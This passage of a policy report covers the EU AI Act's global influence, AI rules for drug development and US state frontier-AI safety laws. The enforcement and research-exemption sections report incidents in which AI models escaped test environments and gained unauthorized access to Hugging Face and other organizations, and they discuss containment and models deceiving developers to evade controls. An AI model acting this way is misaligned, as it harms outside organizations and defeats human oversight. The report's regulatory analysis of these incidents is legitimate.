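| Microsoft | Signed in full | Wrote that it "may" filter illegal content in certain ways |
| Mistral AI | Signed in full | Separate summaries; did not identify its web crawlers |
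| OpenAI | Signed in full | A summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | A summary that does not mention removing child sexual abuse material |
| MiniMax | Not signed | The only Chinese developer with a summary |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese developers | Not signed | No summaries |

No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the Commission's template calls for them. The summaries are therefore less useful to a newspaper or scientific publisher that wants to know whether a company used its work. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported a similar problem in January 2026, when the leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data.

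The lab's count of 20 missing summaries is less certain than the 39 it found, partly because the number missing depends on what counts as a separate model. The researchers acknowledge that one summary might cover both GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna if OpenAI derived Sol from Luna without large changes. They also found the documents very hard to locate, so they may have missed some.

These documents are still good evidence that the Act changed something outside Europe. American companies published information in a European format, for anyone in the world to read, and xAI did so without having signed the relevant chapter. But the change is mainly in what developers publish. A developer can describe its training data without changing how it collects that data, and many of the descriptions are too vague to show whether collection changed. The absence of summaries from Chinese developers also suggests that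 offering a model in Europe was not enough to make every developer comply.

### Which duties can stop at the border

Few companies would pay to train a second advanced model just for Europe, so a rule that affects training will usually change the model worldwide or keep it out of the EU. But many of the Act's duties don't affect training, and a company can easily limit some of them to European customers or regulators.

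| Duty | Can a developer limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes, although it has to write them in any case |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, by giving it only to customers that sell in the EU |
| Copyright policy | Only in part, because it concerns data collected before training |
| Public summary of training data | No, once the summary is online |
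| Safety tests | No, if the same model is sold everywhere |
| Measures to reduce risks | Some of them |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, by sending them only to the Commission |
| Protection of the model from hackers | Rarely, because the same servers and staff often handle all markets |

The copyright duty is unusually broad. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, it applies wherever the training took place, so an American developer can't escape it by training in a country with looser copyright law. But the developer might respect European publishers' requests to keep their work out of training data and ignore similar requests from publishers elsewhere. The duty would then mainly benefit rights holders in Europe, even though users everywhere would get the same model.

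Safety measures also differ in whether they reach beyond Europe. The July 2026 amendment bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Its recitals list several acceptable measures. Cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse would usually protect people everywhere, while an output filter or a restriction on who may use the model could apply only to users in Europe. The provider may choose whichever works, so the same rule could change a model worldwide at one company and only in Europe at another.

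Testing is the clearest example of a duty that is hard to limit to one region. If a developer finds before release that its model can help someone break into a hospital's network, that finding applies everywhere it sells the model. The developer can still add safeguards only where the law requires them. Testing a model sold worldwide is therefore weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than adding safeguards worldwide, especially if the developer would have run the test anyway.

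Release dates and product features are much easier to vary by region. A company can switch off a function for European accounts, or delay a European release by a few months, without altering the model.

### Products that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the AI governance research group GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, about 26%.

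These figures imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in its data to regulation, mostly data protection law and particularly its effect on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. This finding is limited evidence about the Act's effects, because the Act's model rules covered only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

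Companies have also delayed individual features and products, for reasons that are often disputed.

| Product | United States | EU | Law the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's advanced voice feature | 2024 | October 2024 | AI Act, reportedly |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | Late February 2025 | Not given |
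| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | No date at the announcement | Digital Markets Act |

The dates for Sora and Apple Intelligence come from Euronews (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) doubted that the AI Act explained the ChatGPT delay. Press accounts cited the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions, but that ban covers only workplaces and education. OpenAI released the feature in the EU a few months after the Act entered into force, and the ban had not changed.

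A company can vary what it offers by device as well as by region. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that users in the EU would get the assistant on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. A Commission spokesman told Newsday that nothing in that law prevented the launch and that the decision was Apple's alone.

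Companies have an interest in blaming regulation, and CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect them of delaying products to make a political point. GovAI's analysis is more useful than a company's statement because it covers many releases, but GovAI had to infer the reasons for delays from public sources. Nine of its cases seem to have had causes other than regulation, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

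Delays also affect consumers and software vendors differently. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model on one index of AI ability at its release. Europeans waited 71 days to use it through Anthropic's web app, but developers in Europe, including research vendors, could build products on it from the first day.

Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that European access may now depend more on American security policy, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos. So far there is little sign that the AI Act itself has driven general-purpose models out of Europe.

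### Companies that cite the Act

The most quoted figure on the Act's influence abroad comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study of what companies around the world disclose about AI. Hajdari reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are based outside the EU. These companies make up far less than half of all companies worldwide, or of those outside Europe.

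The study covered 2,973 companies, or 2,972 according to its page of key statistics. Only 13% of them, about 386, said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53%, or about 205, cited the AI Act. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47% were outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the whole sample.

Nearly 40% of those 96 companies are information technology firms. About 35% of the 96 are American, and about 24% come from European countries outside the EU, mainly the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway. Norway normally adopts EU rules for the single market, so a Norwegian company that cites the Act may be preparing for its own country's law.

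The data record only where each company has its head office, so they don't support Hajdari's opening claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a company based in New York if it sells an AI system in Paris, and Hajdari notes that the Act covers systems used in the EU. Many of the 96 companies probably cite the law because it applies to them.

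A better test would look only at companies without European customers, much as Peukert and colleagues studied a group of websites outside the GDPR's scope. If those companies also cited the Act, the reason might be habit, a customer's demand or the expectation of a similar law at home. The published percentages do not separate these companies from those with a large European business.

Citing a law is also weak evidence of following it. The study relied on public disclosures, and a sustainability report can mention the Act in one sentence. Across the whole sample, 43.7% of companies announced an AI strategy, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. According to Hajdari, companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight. The Act may have improved their governance, or companies that already had good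 governance may have been more likely to study foreign laws and write about them.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based." That fairly describes which companies mention the Act, but the study provides much less evidence about whether any of them now builds, buys or checks AI differently because of it.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission started by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August 2026 (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Such a request may come before a formal investigation, but it does not mean that the Commission suspects the company of wrongdoing.

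In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed the same month that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents about the incidents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

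Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the topics of the Commission's requests in October without naming the companies. The topics included external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The last topic concerns what happens inside a laboratory, usually in the United States, before any European can use the model. Few other European rules in this report apply so early in a product's development or so far from the product a European buys.

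On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Reuters carried the news the same day, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). But a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal case, and any fine would come later.

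The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. A regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how the Commission will get access to a model, appoint outside experts and hear the company's side, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

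Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, understated these powers when he told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can do no more than impose fines and cannot restrict models from the European market. His stronger point is that recalling a model anyone can download does little once copies are on thousands of computers.

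The Commission may also lack staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that before the office's enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. They have to supervise more than 30 companies, some of which have far more employees testing a single model. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission called to a special meeting on October 9 to discuss models escaping human control.

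### Does the research exemption cover an escaped model?

The AI Act's exemption for work before release could defeat a case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Both incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. If they are right, a developer must explain a model's risks to the EU once the model goes on sale, but does not have to explain how safely it tested the model.

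The Commission could answer that the models were already on the market in the legal sense. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model "might constitute market placement," and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's recitals give this some support, because they treat a developer's own model as on the market when the developer uses it in its business, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might count as on the market under this rule. A model that only takes part in a security exercise is a harder case, though the organizations it hacked could argue that their rights were affected.

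The Commission might instead rely on the exception for real-world testing, because a model that breaks into a real company's servers is no longer in a simulated environment. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does on purpose, to collect data about how a system performs, and neither company meant its test to leave the laboratory.

Another part of the Act suggests that lawmakers did not want to ignore models before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The notification duty makes it harder to argue that the law has nothing to do with unreleased models, but it does not establish that developers must contain them.

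Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation instead of deciding case by case. He thinks the EU should amend the law if the exemption turns out to cover such incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental model starts operating in the real world.

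Their concern is reasonable, since an unreleased model can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. But there is also a good reason for the exemption, because a university or small company might avoid testing for dangerous behavior at all if every experiment carried the duties of a commercial release. A narrower rule could exempt ordinary experiments and require containment and incident reports only for tests of the most advanced models. Because a developer usually keeps its models in the same few computing systems, a European rule on containment would be hard to limit to Europe.

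If OpenAI or Anthropic improves its containment, researchers will struggle to tell whether the Commission was responsible. Both companies already had strong reasons to prevent another escape, including embarrassment and possible lawsuits from the organizations their models attacked.

### How far will the Act's influence spread?

The case for wide influence is strongest for general-purpose models. The final Act covers them, which was still uncertain when Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast. The Act affects training less than it might have, since most of the duties concern documents, tests and security. But there are few developers, most of the largest have signed the Code, and they sell much the same models everywhere.

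Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted a smaller global effect in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022). Engler thought the Act would strongly affect AI built into internationally traded products, although foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards. Software for hiring or education would change worldwide if it ran on an international platform, but developers building a system for schools or employers in one country outside the EU would have little reason to follow European rules. Because the EU delayed its high-risk rules, most of these predictions can't be tested before December 2027. Engler also wrote before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, so these doubts apply better to products built on such models than to the models themselves.

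Engler did expect most websites and apps to adopt the requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A company could easily limit this notice to Europe, but showing it to everyone costs almost nothing. The choice depends on whether the company thinks the notice will annoy or reassure its customers. Companies will probably disagree about that, as they do about cookie banners.

In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu doubt that the Act's wide influence would serve even the EU's own aims. The Act borrows much of its method from product safety law, which relies on technical standards and on companies' assessments of their own products. That method is better suited to preventing injuries from machines than to protecting people from discrimination or surveillance. A country that copied the Act could end up with a lot of paperwork and weak protection for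 rights. The objection applies less to testing whether a model can attack a computer network, which is closer to an ordinary safety test.

The July 2026 amendment supports Crum's expectation that regulators would borrow from one another selectively. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before they had applied and softened its rule on staff training after companies complained about the burden. A government that copied the 2024 text word for word would have adopted deadlines that the EU could not meet. A government that waited could study the Commission's first cases against model providers, including how the EU resolves the dispute over unreleased models, before deciding what to copy.

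## AI tools in drug development: duties of sponsors, contractors and model providers

The AI Act places its duties on the company that puts a model or an AI system on the market. Drug regulators instead hold the sponsor responsible for its contractors' work. When a contract research organization uses a vendor's software that runs on another company's language model, both kinds of rule may apply to the same task, and a duty can be missed.

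### How much AI the regulators see

A company running a trial can use AI to find eligible patients in hospital records, check a database for odd entries, sort reports of side effects or draft documents for a regulator. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug center handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. Many of them concerned cancer or neurology, Henderson reports in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. One analysis counted about 29 applications in 2019 and more than 100 in 2021, though Henderson warns that counting methods differ.

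These figures end in 2023, when few companies had much experience with large language models. They also don't show whether the sponsor, a CRO or a vendor ran the model. Some uses may never appear in a submission. A CRO that uses a language model to sort hospitals' emails, for example, has little reason to mention it in an application for approval.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible, meaning that there is enough evidence to trust it in one particular role. The company should:

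1. define the question that the model will help to answer;
2. describe the model's role and any other evidence that bears on the question;
3. assess the risk;
4. plan how to show that the model is credible;
5. carry out the plan;
6. record the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

The risk depends on how much influence the model has on the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial patients can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The risk is high because a mistake could kill someone and the decision rests on the model alone. In the other example, a model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume. A mistake would also be serious, but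 the risk is medium because the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch.

For a high-risk model, the FDA may request a description of its architecture, its parameters (the internal values set by training) and its test results. A company that started from a pre-trained model should also identify the data used to train that model. A company that built a small model from its own trial records can provide all of this, but one that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot, because the developer keeps much of the information secret.

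The draft does not cover drug discovery, although Henderson notes that the EMA's framework does. The draft also excludes uses that only make a company more efficient, such as help with writing a submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety or the reliability of a study.

The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would not bind anyone. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official now at the CRO Parexel, told PharmaVoice that the FDA's policy on sponsors' use of AI had not changed. Fakhouri estimated that even the fastest guidance would take about a year, which is "very slow" for AI. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug center also plans guidance on checking AI-based software used in manufacturing and clinical investigations, but the center does not have to stick to its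 list of planned guidance. The FDA has also asked for comments on a pilot of AI in early trials. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that this request creates no new legal requirements.

Newer FDA documents may call these tools "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," because a September 2026 executive order changed the term federal agencies use (FDA, 2026).

### Ten joint principles and a European ban

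On January 14, 2026, the EMA and FDA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for a clearly defined role for each model, testing in proportion to risk, traceable data and regular re-evaluation. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the principles as points for sponsors to consider. They are not formal guidance, but Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, expects them to shape future guidance from both agencies.

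The principles do not assign duties to particular companies. One of them is that "AI technologies adhere to" relevant legal and technical standards, which leaves open whether the sponsor, the CRO, the vendor or the model provider should ensure this. A sponsor could copy all ten principles into a contract, but the CRO would struggle to tell from them whether it had complied.

A European draft on drug manufacturing, *Annex 22*, is much more specific. EU inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, as an addition to the EU's manufacturing guide. It covers models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use large language models for these critical tasks, nor any model that keeps learning during use or can give different answers to the same input. For less critical work, they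 may use a language model if a qualified person is responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

The draft also makes the manufacturer responsible for reviewing a model's training and testing records, even if a supplier did that work. A manufacturer that can't get those records from its supplier therefore can't use the model for a critical task without violating the annex.

The inspectors say they exclude language models because the models' output can vary. This is a weak reason for excluding all of them, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can often configure it to repeat the same answer. A better reason might be that language models accept almost any text as input, and a company can test only a tiny fraction of what staff might type. The ban could affect many manufacturers' plans, since 61% of respondents in a survey cited by European Pharmaceutical Review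 had plans for AI-based natural language interfaces in the next twelve months.

The Irish drug regulator explains that Annex 22 came out of a revision of the EU's general rules for computers in drug manufacturing (HPRA, 2026). The public consultation ended in October 2025. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the inspectors aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a draft on October 19.

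Annex 22 would not apply to clinical trials, but a vendor that sells software to factories and trial departments might adopt one policy for both. PIC/S also has members outside Europe, so other countries could copy Annex 22 into their own manufacturing guides.

| Document | Latest known status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on credible models | Draft in July 2026; not binding even when final | Sponsors and others that rely on AI evidence |
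| Joint EMA and FDA principles | Published January 2026; not binding | No company named |
| EU manufacturing Annex 22 | Draft in October 2026 | Drug manufacturers |
| E6(R3) | In effect in the EU since July 2025; binding where national law or a regulator makes it so | Sponsors and trial doctors, and contractors through their contracts |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Model providers |

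### What E6(R3) requires of software

Of the four drug documents in the table, E6(R3) has the most practical force in a trial today. Its rules cover all computerized systems, so they apply to a sponsor's AI tools even though the FDA's guidance on AI is only a draft.

In the version published by the European Medicines Agency, whoever is responsible for a system must make sure it is validated, even if another company developed it. Validation means that tests have shown the system to be complete, accurate and reliable for its purpose. Later changes need validation too, to a degree that depends on their risk. For important data, the system should preserve the original entry alongside any correction, and staff should not disable the audit trail, the log of who changed what and when.

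The sponsor should keep a list of the important systems it deploys, with each system's use, validation status, security measures and the person in charge. Contractors need a way to report defects to the sponsor. There should also be a backup plan in case a system failure cuts off access to data that patients' safety depends on.

E6(R3) also covers software developers. Companies that develop a system for trials on a sponsor's behalf should know its intended purpose and the regulations that apply. A vendor of trial software clearly fits this description, but the developer of a general-purpose model probably does not, because it built the model for general use and may not know that anyone uses it in a trial.

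### From Boston to Hyderabad

Suppose a drug company in Boston sponsors a trial at American and German hospitals. It hires a contract research organization (CRO) in Hyderabad to process reports of adverse events, the medical problems that patients have during the trial. The CRO licenses a tool from a software vendor. When an eight-page report arrives, the tool sends the text to a general-purpose model on the model provider's servers and gets back a half-page summary. A doctor at the CRO reads the summary and judges whether the event was serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. If it was all three, the sponsor has to report it quickly to regulators.

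One day the model leaves out an abnormal liver test. The doctor records an ordinary fainting episode, and no urgent report goes out.

Whether the FDA's draft guidance covers this tool depends on what the doctor reads. If the doctor always reads the full report first, the tool only saves typing and probably counts as an efficiency measure. If the doctor reads only the summary, the model strongly influences a decision that could endanger other patients, so the risk is high. A doctor who reads the summary and then checks the important passages in the original might lower the risk to medium, as the batch samples do for the vials.

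The vendor needs a large test to show that the tool is reliable. If it compares 300 summaries with the original reports and finds no serious omissions, it can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a tool that made such an omission in 1% of summaries would pass this test with a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But in a trial with 4,000 reports, even a 1% rate would mean about 40 serious omissions.

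Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how well people do the same job. Trial sponsors could borrow the draft Annex 22's rule that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If the CRO's staff used to omit something serious from 2% of their summaries, the tool would cut the expected number of such summaries from 80 to 40. The CRO would have to measure its staff's error rate to know this. Under the FDA's draft, the company should also test the doctor and the tool together, since a doctor may overlook a gap in a well-written summary.

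A regulator that wanted to check all this could expect different evidence from each company.

| Company | Evidence | How the regulator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor in Boston | The tool's validation status; its assessment of the CRO; a report on the model's credibility, if the FDA's draft applies | Directly, in a submission or an inspection |
| CRO in Hyderabad | Procedures and training records; lists of users; original reports, summaries and doctors' corrections | Inspection under its contract with the sponsor |
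| Vendor | Test plans and results; a history of changes; logs of what the tool sent and received | From the CRO or sponsor, or by inspection if the contract allows it |
| Model provider | Published documents and anything promised to the vendor | Usually only through the vendor |

The sponsor does not always send this evidence to the FDA and may instead keep the credibility report to show inspectors on request. Companies normally keep such records for safety reports on drugs already on sale. A regulator might then learn about the tool only by visiting the CRO or asking the right question, so the regulator's control of the market is a weaker incentive here than it is for trial results.

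### Where the contracts stop

If the model provider replaces its model in March, the vendor's tests from January are out of date, and under E6(R3) the change needs validation. The vendor can test the change only if it knows about it. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each of 300 summaries, each round of testing takes 50 hours, or 200 hours a year if the provider updates the model quarterly. The vendor could avoid much of this work if its contract guaranteed access to a fixed version and several months' notice before the provider withdrew it.

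Medical device makers can agree with the FDA in advance on how they will update AI software. Henderson reports that no equivalent plan exists for drugs, although the FDA's draft mentions older procedures companies can use for manufacturing changes. A sponsor therefore has no comparable way to get advance approval for updates to a safety tool used in trials.

An audit trail is easier to arrange. The vendor can record each report it sends, the instructions sent with it, the model's version and the summary it gets back, while the CRO records the doctor's corrections. These records would show that the liver test disappeared, but not why. An inspector might learn little more at the model provider's offices, because developers often can't explain a particular output either.

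The model provider may argue that it has no duties under E6(R3). It could be seen as a subcontractor that writes summaries, which would bring its work under the sponsor's oversight. The model could also be seen as a component of the vendor's software, like a database program, whose maker nobody expects drug inspectors to visit. The second view is more practical, but it overlooks that the model's summaries can omit some of a patient's symptoms, which is not a choice a database program makes. A reasonable compromise would be for the model provider to promise fixed versions and warnings about known faults, without having to accept visits from drug inspectors.

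Data protection law may impose stricter duties on the model provider than drug law does. If reports on German patients pass through the provider's servers, the provider probably needs a processor contract under the GDPR. That contract would require it to keep the reports secure, but not to summarize them accurately.

If the vendor can't get enough information about the model, the sponsor can still, under the FDA's draft, test the tool more thoroughly, add other safeguards, make the decision depend less on the model, or abandon the tool. In Hyderabad, doctors could go back to reading every full report. This might satisfy a regulator without any help from the model provider, but it would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The rule would then change how the CRO works but not what the model provider does.

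### The same tool with a downloaded model

The vendor could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the patients' reports no longer go to a model provider.

A vendor that runs its own copy of a model avoids unannounced updates. It can record a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files, and use it years later to show an inspector that nobody has altered them. It can also run an old report through the same model again. The model's provider cannot switch off the vendor's copy in the middle of a trial, a risk that users of hosted models do face, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models showed.

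But a model that never changes also keeps its faults. If researchers discover that it often drops the word "no" from phrases such as "no fever," no contract obliges its developer to tell the vendor. Common open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0 provide the software without warranty. The AI Act doesn't require this disclosure either, because its duty to inform vendors does not cover most free, open-source models.

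| What a regulator may want to check | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| The version has not changed | Depends on the model provider | The vendor can prove it |
| Architecture and parameters | Usually secret | Available in the files |
| Training data | Whatever the developer publishes | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Accuracy in this task | The vendor can test it | The vendor can test it |
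| Records of use | The vendor has its own logs but may not see the provider's | The vendor controls all the logs |
| Warnings about new faults | Depends on the contract | The vendor has to look for them |

A reviewer can't tell from a model's billions of parameters whether it will detect a liver test. Information about the training data would be more useful, partly because it affects how far the reviewer can trust the vendor's tests. Under the FDA's draft, test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model. If the vendor tests the tool on published case reports, the model may have been trained on those same reports, which would make its score too high.

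This is easier to fix with a downloaded model, because the vendor can test it on reports written after the download, which cannot have been in its training data. With a hosted model that the provider keeps updating, the vendor would need confidential reports or new ones for each version.

A cloud company could also run the open-weight model for the vendor. The vendor would then have a supplier that could sign a contract, keep the version fixed and provide technical support. But the cloud company did not train the model, so it may know no more than the vendor about the training data.

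For a tool that handles safety reports, a downloaded model is probably the better choice if the vendor has the staff to test and secure it. A small vendor without such staff may do better with a hosted model, if it has enough bargaining power to get a good contract.

### What companies are doing

CROs have started preparing for these rules before they are final. Henderson reports that Parexel hired a vice president for AI and digital policy in mid-2025 to help sponsors deal with them, and that ICON, another large CRO, published advice on an earlier FDA discussion paper. Fakhouri, who is listed as a contact for questions in the FDA's 2025 draft, now works for Parexel. A nonbinding American draft can therefore influence a multinational contractor through the people the contractor hires, much as European compliance staff may have spread the GDPR inside American companies.

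Hiring an adviser is weak evidence that a CRO tests its tools properly, and advice to sponsors may partly be marketing. Contracts with model providers would be better evidence, but companies usually keep them confidential. Inspectors could find out more easily by asking each CRO they visit which AI tools it uses, which model version each tool runs on, and when the tool was last tested. Regulators could publish the combined answers without naming any company. A CRO that follows E6(R3) should already have most of this information.

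### Does the AI Act's research exemption apply?

In *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expects most uses of AI in developing, making and monitoring medicines to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. A tool that counts as a medical device could be an exception, and a model that decides which patients can go home might be such a device. The FDA similarly warns that some models may be devices under American law.

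Some tools may fall outside the Act because it exempts AI made and used solely for scientific research. A model that the Boston company builds only to design new molecules would probably qualify. The adverse event tool is a harder case because, although it arguably serves research in a trial, research is not its only purpose if the CRO also uses it for drugs already on sale. A vendor that sells the same product for both uses would have trouble claiming the exemption.

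The underlying general-purpose model would not qualify for the exemption in either case, so its provider still has duties under the AI Act if the model is on the EU market. The exemption also does not affect drug regulation, so an exempt tool still needs validation under E6(R3).

If the vendor argues that its tool is exempt from the Act, the model provider may reply that it doesn't owe the vendor the technical documents the Act requires. A vendor that needs those documents to validate its tool might be better off accepting that the Act applies.

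## Common AI safety rules across countries

Drug regulators agreed on a common standard partly to spare companies from repeating trials for each market. Developers of the most advanced AI models may soon complain of similar duplication. The EU, California and New York all have laws on managing the most serious risks of these models, and the US Congress is considering more. One set of tests can already meet much of what the three laws require, but each government judges the results for itself.

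### The Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically on the safety of "frontier" (most advanced) models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The closest European text is the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed.

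| Duty | EU Code of Practice and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Published | Published |
| Risk assessment | Full report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market | Public summary at release; confidential summaries about internal use | Public report |
| Incident reports | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours |
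| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exemptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | No audit required |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

The frameworks and risk assessments overlap the most. If a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it can include the detailed results in its report to the EU's AI Office and summarize them in its public reports for the two states. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the report to the AI Office.

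The rules differ most on outside evaluation. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Code requires independent evaluators to test a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers might use the second exemption often while qualified evaluators are scarce. New York dropped mandatory outside audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A developer that followed only the two state laws could therefore do all its own testing.

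A developer planning its procedures around the largest possible fine would start with the European rules, because 3% of a large company's worldwide sales is far more than either state's maximum fine for a single violation.

The similarities are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because some of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast about AI and the Brussels effect, and Marta Ziosi were vice-chairs of the working groups for the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Ziosi also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53. The report describes a law that lets companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The Code's drafters and California's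 legislators could also draw on safety policies that developers had already published.

### One incident and three deadlines

Suppose a developer in San Francisco discovers on March 1, 2027, that a model it sells worldwide has broken into a hospital's computers. If the incident counts under all three sets of rules, New York's deadline for reporting it is March 4, the EU's is March 6 and California's is March 16. The developer could meet all three deadlines by reporting to every regulator on March 4. New York's form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. California's law lists the same four items.

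It is harder to tell whether the break-in counts as a reportable incident. Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify separately. If the break-in injured nobody, the developer might have to tell EU regulators but not California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that New York adopted some of California's key definitions, so New York's law may have the same gap.

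A company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere at almost no cost. Reporting incidents that only one government asks about is riskier, since a report could lead to an investigation or lawsuit. California reduces this risk by exempting the reports from its public records law, according to CalMatters.

Davis Polk notes that New York's new AI office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports. A developer might then follow one American procedure instead of two. The provision does not cover European rules, so a developer that had reported to European regulators would still have to report to New York or the federal government.

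### What developers put in writing

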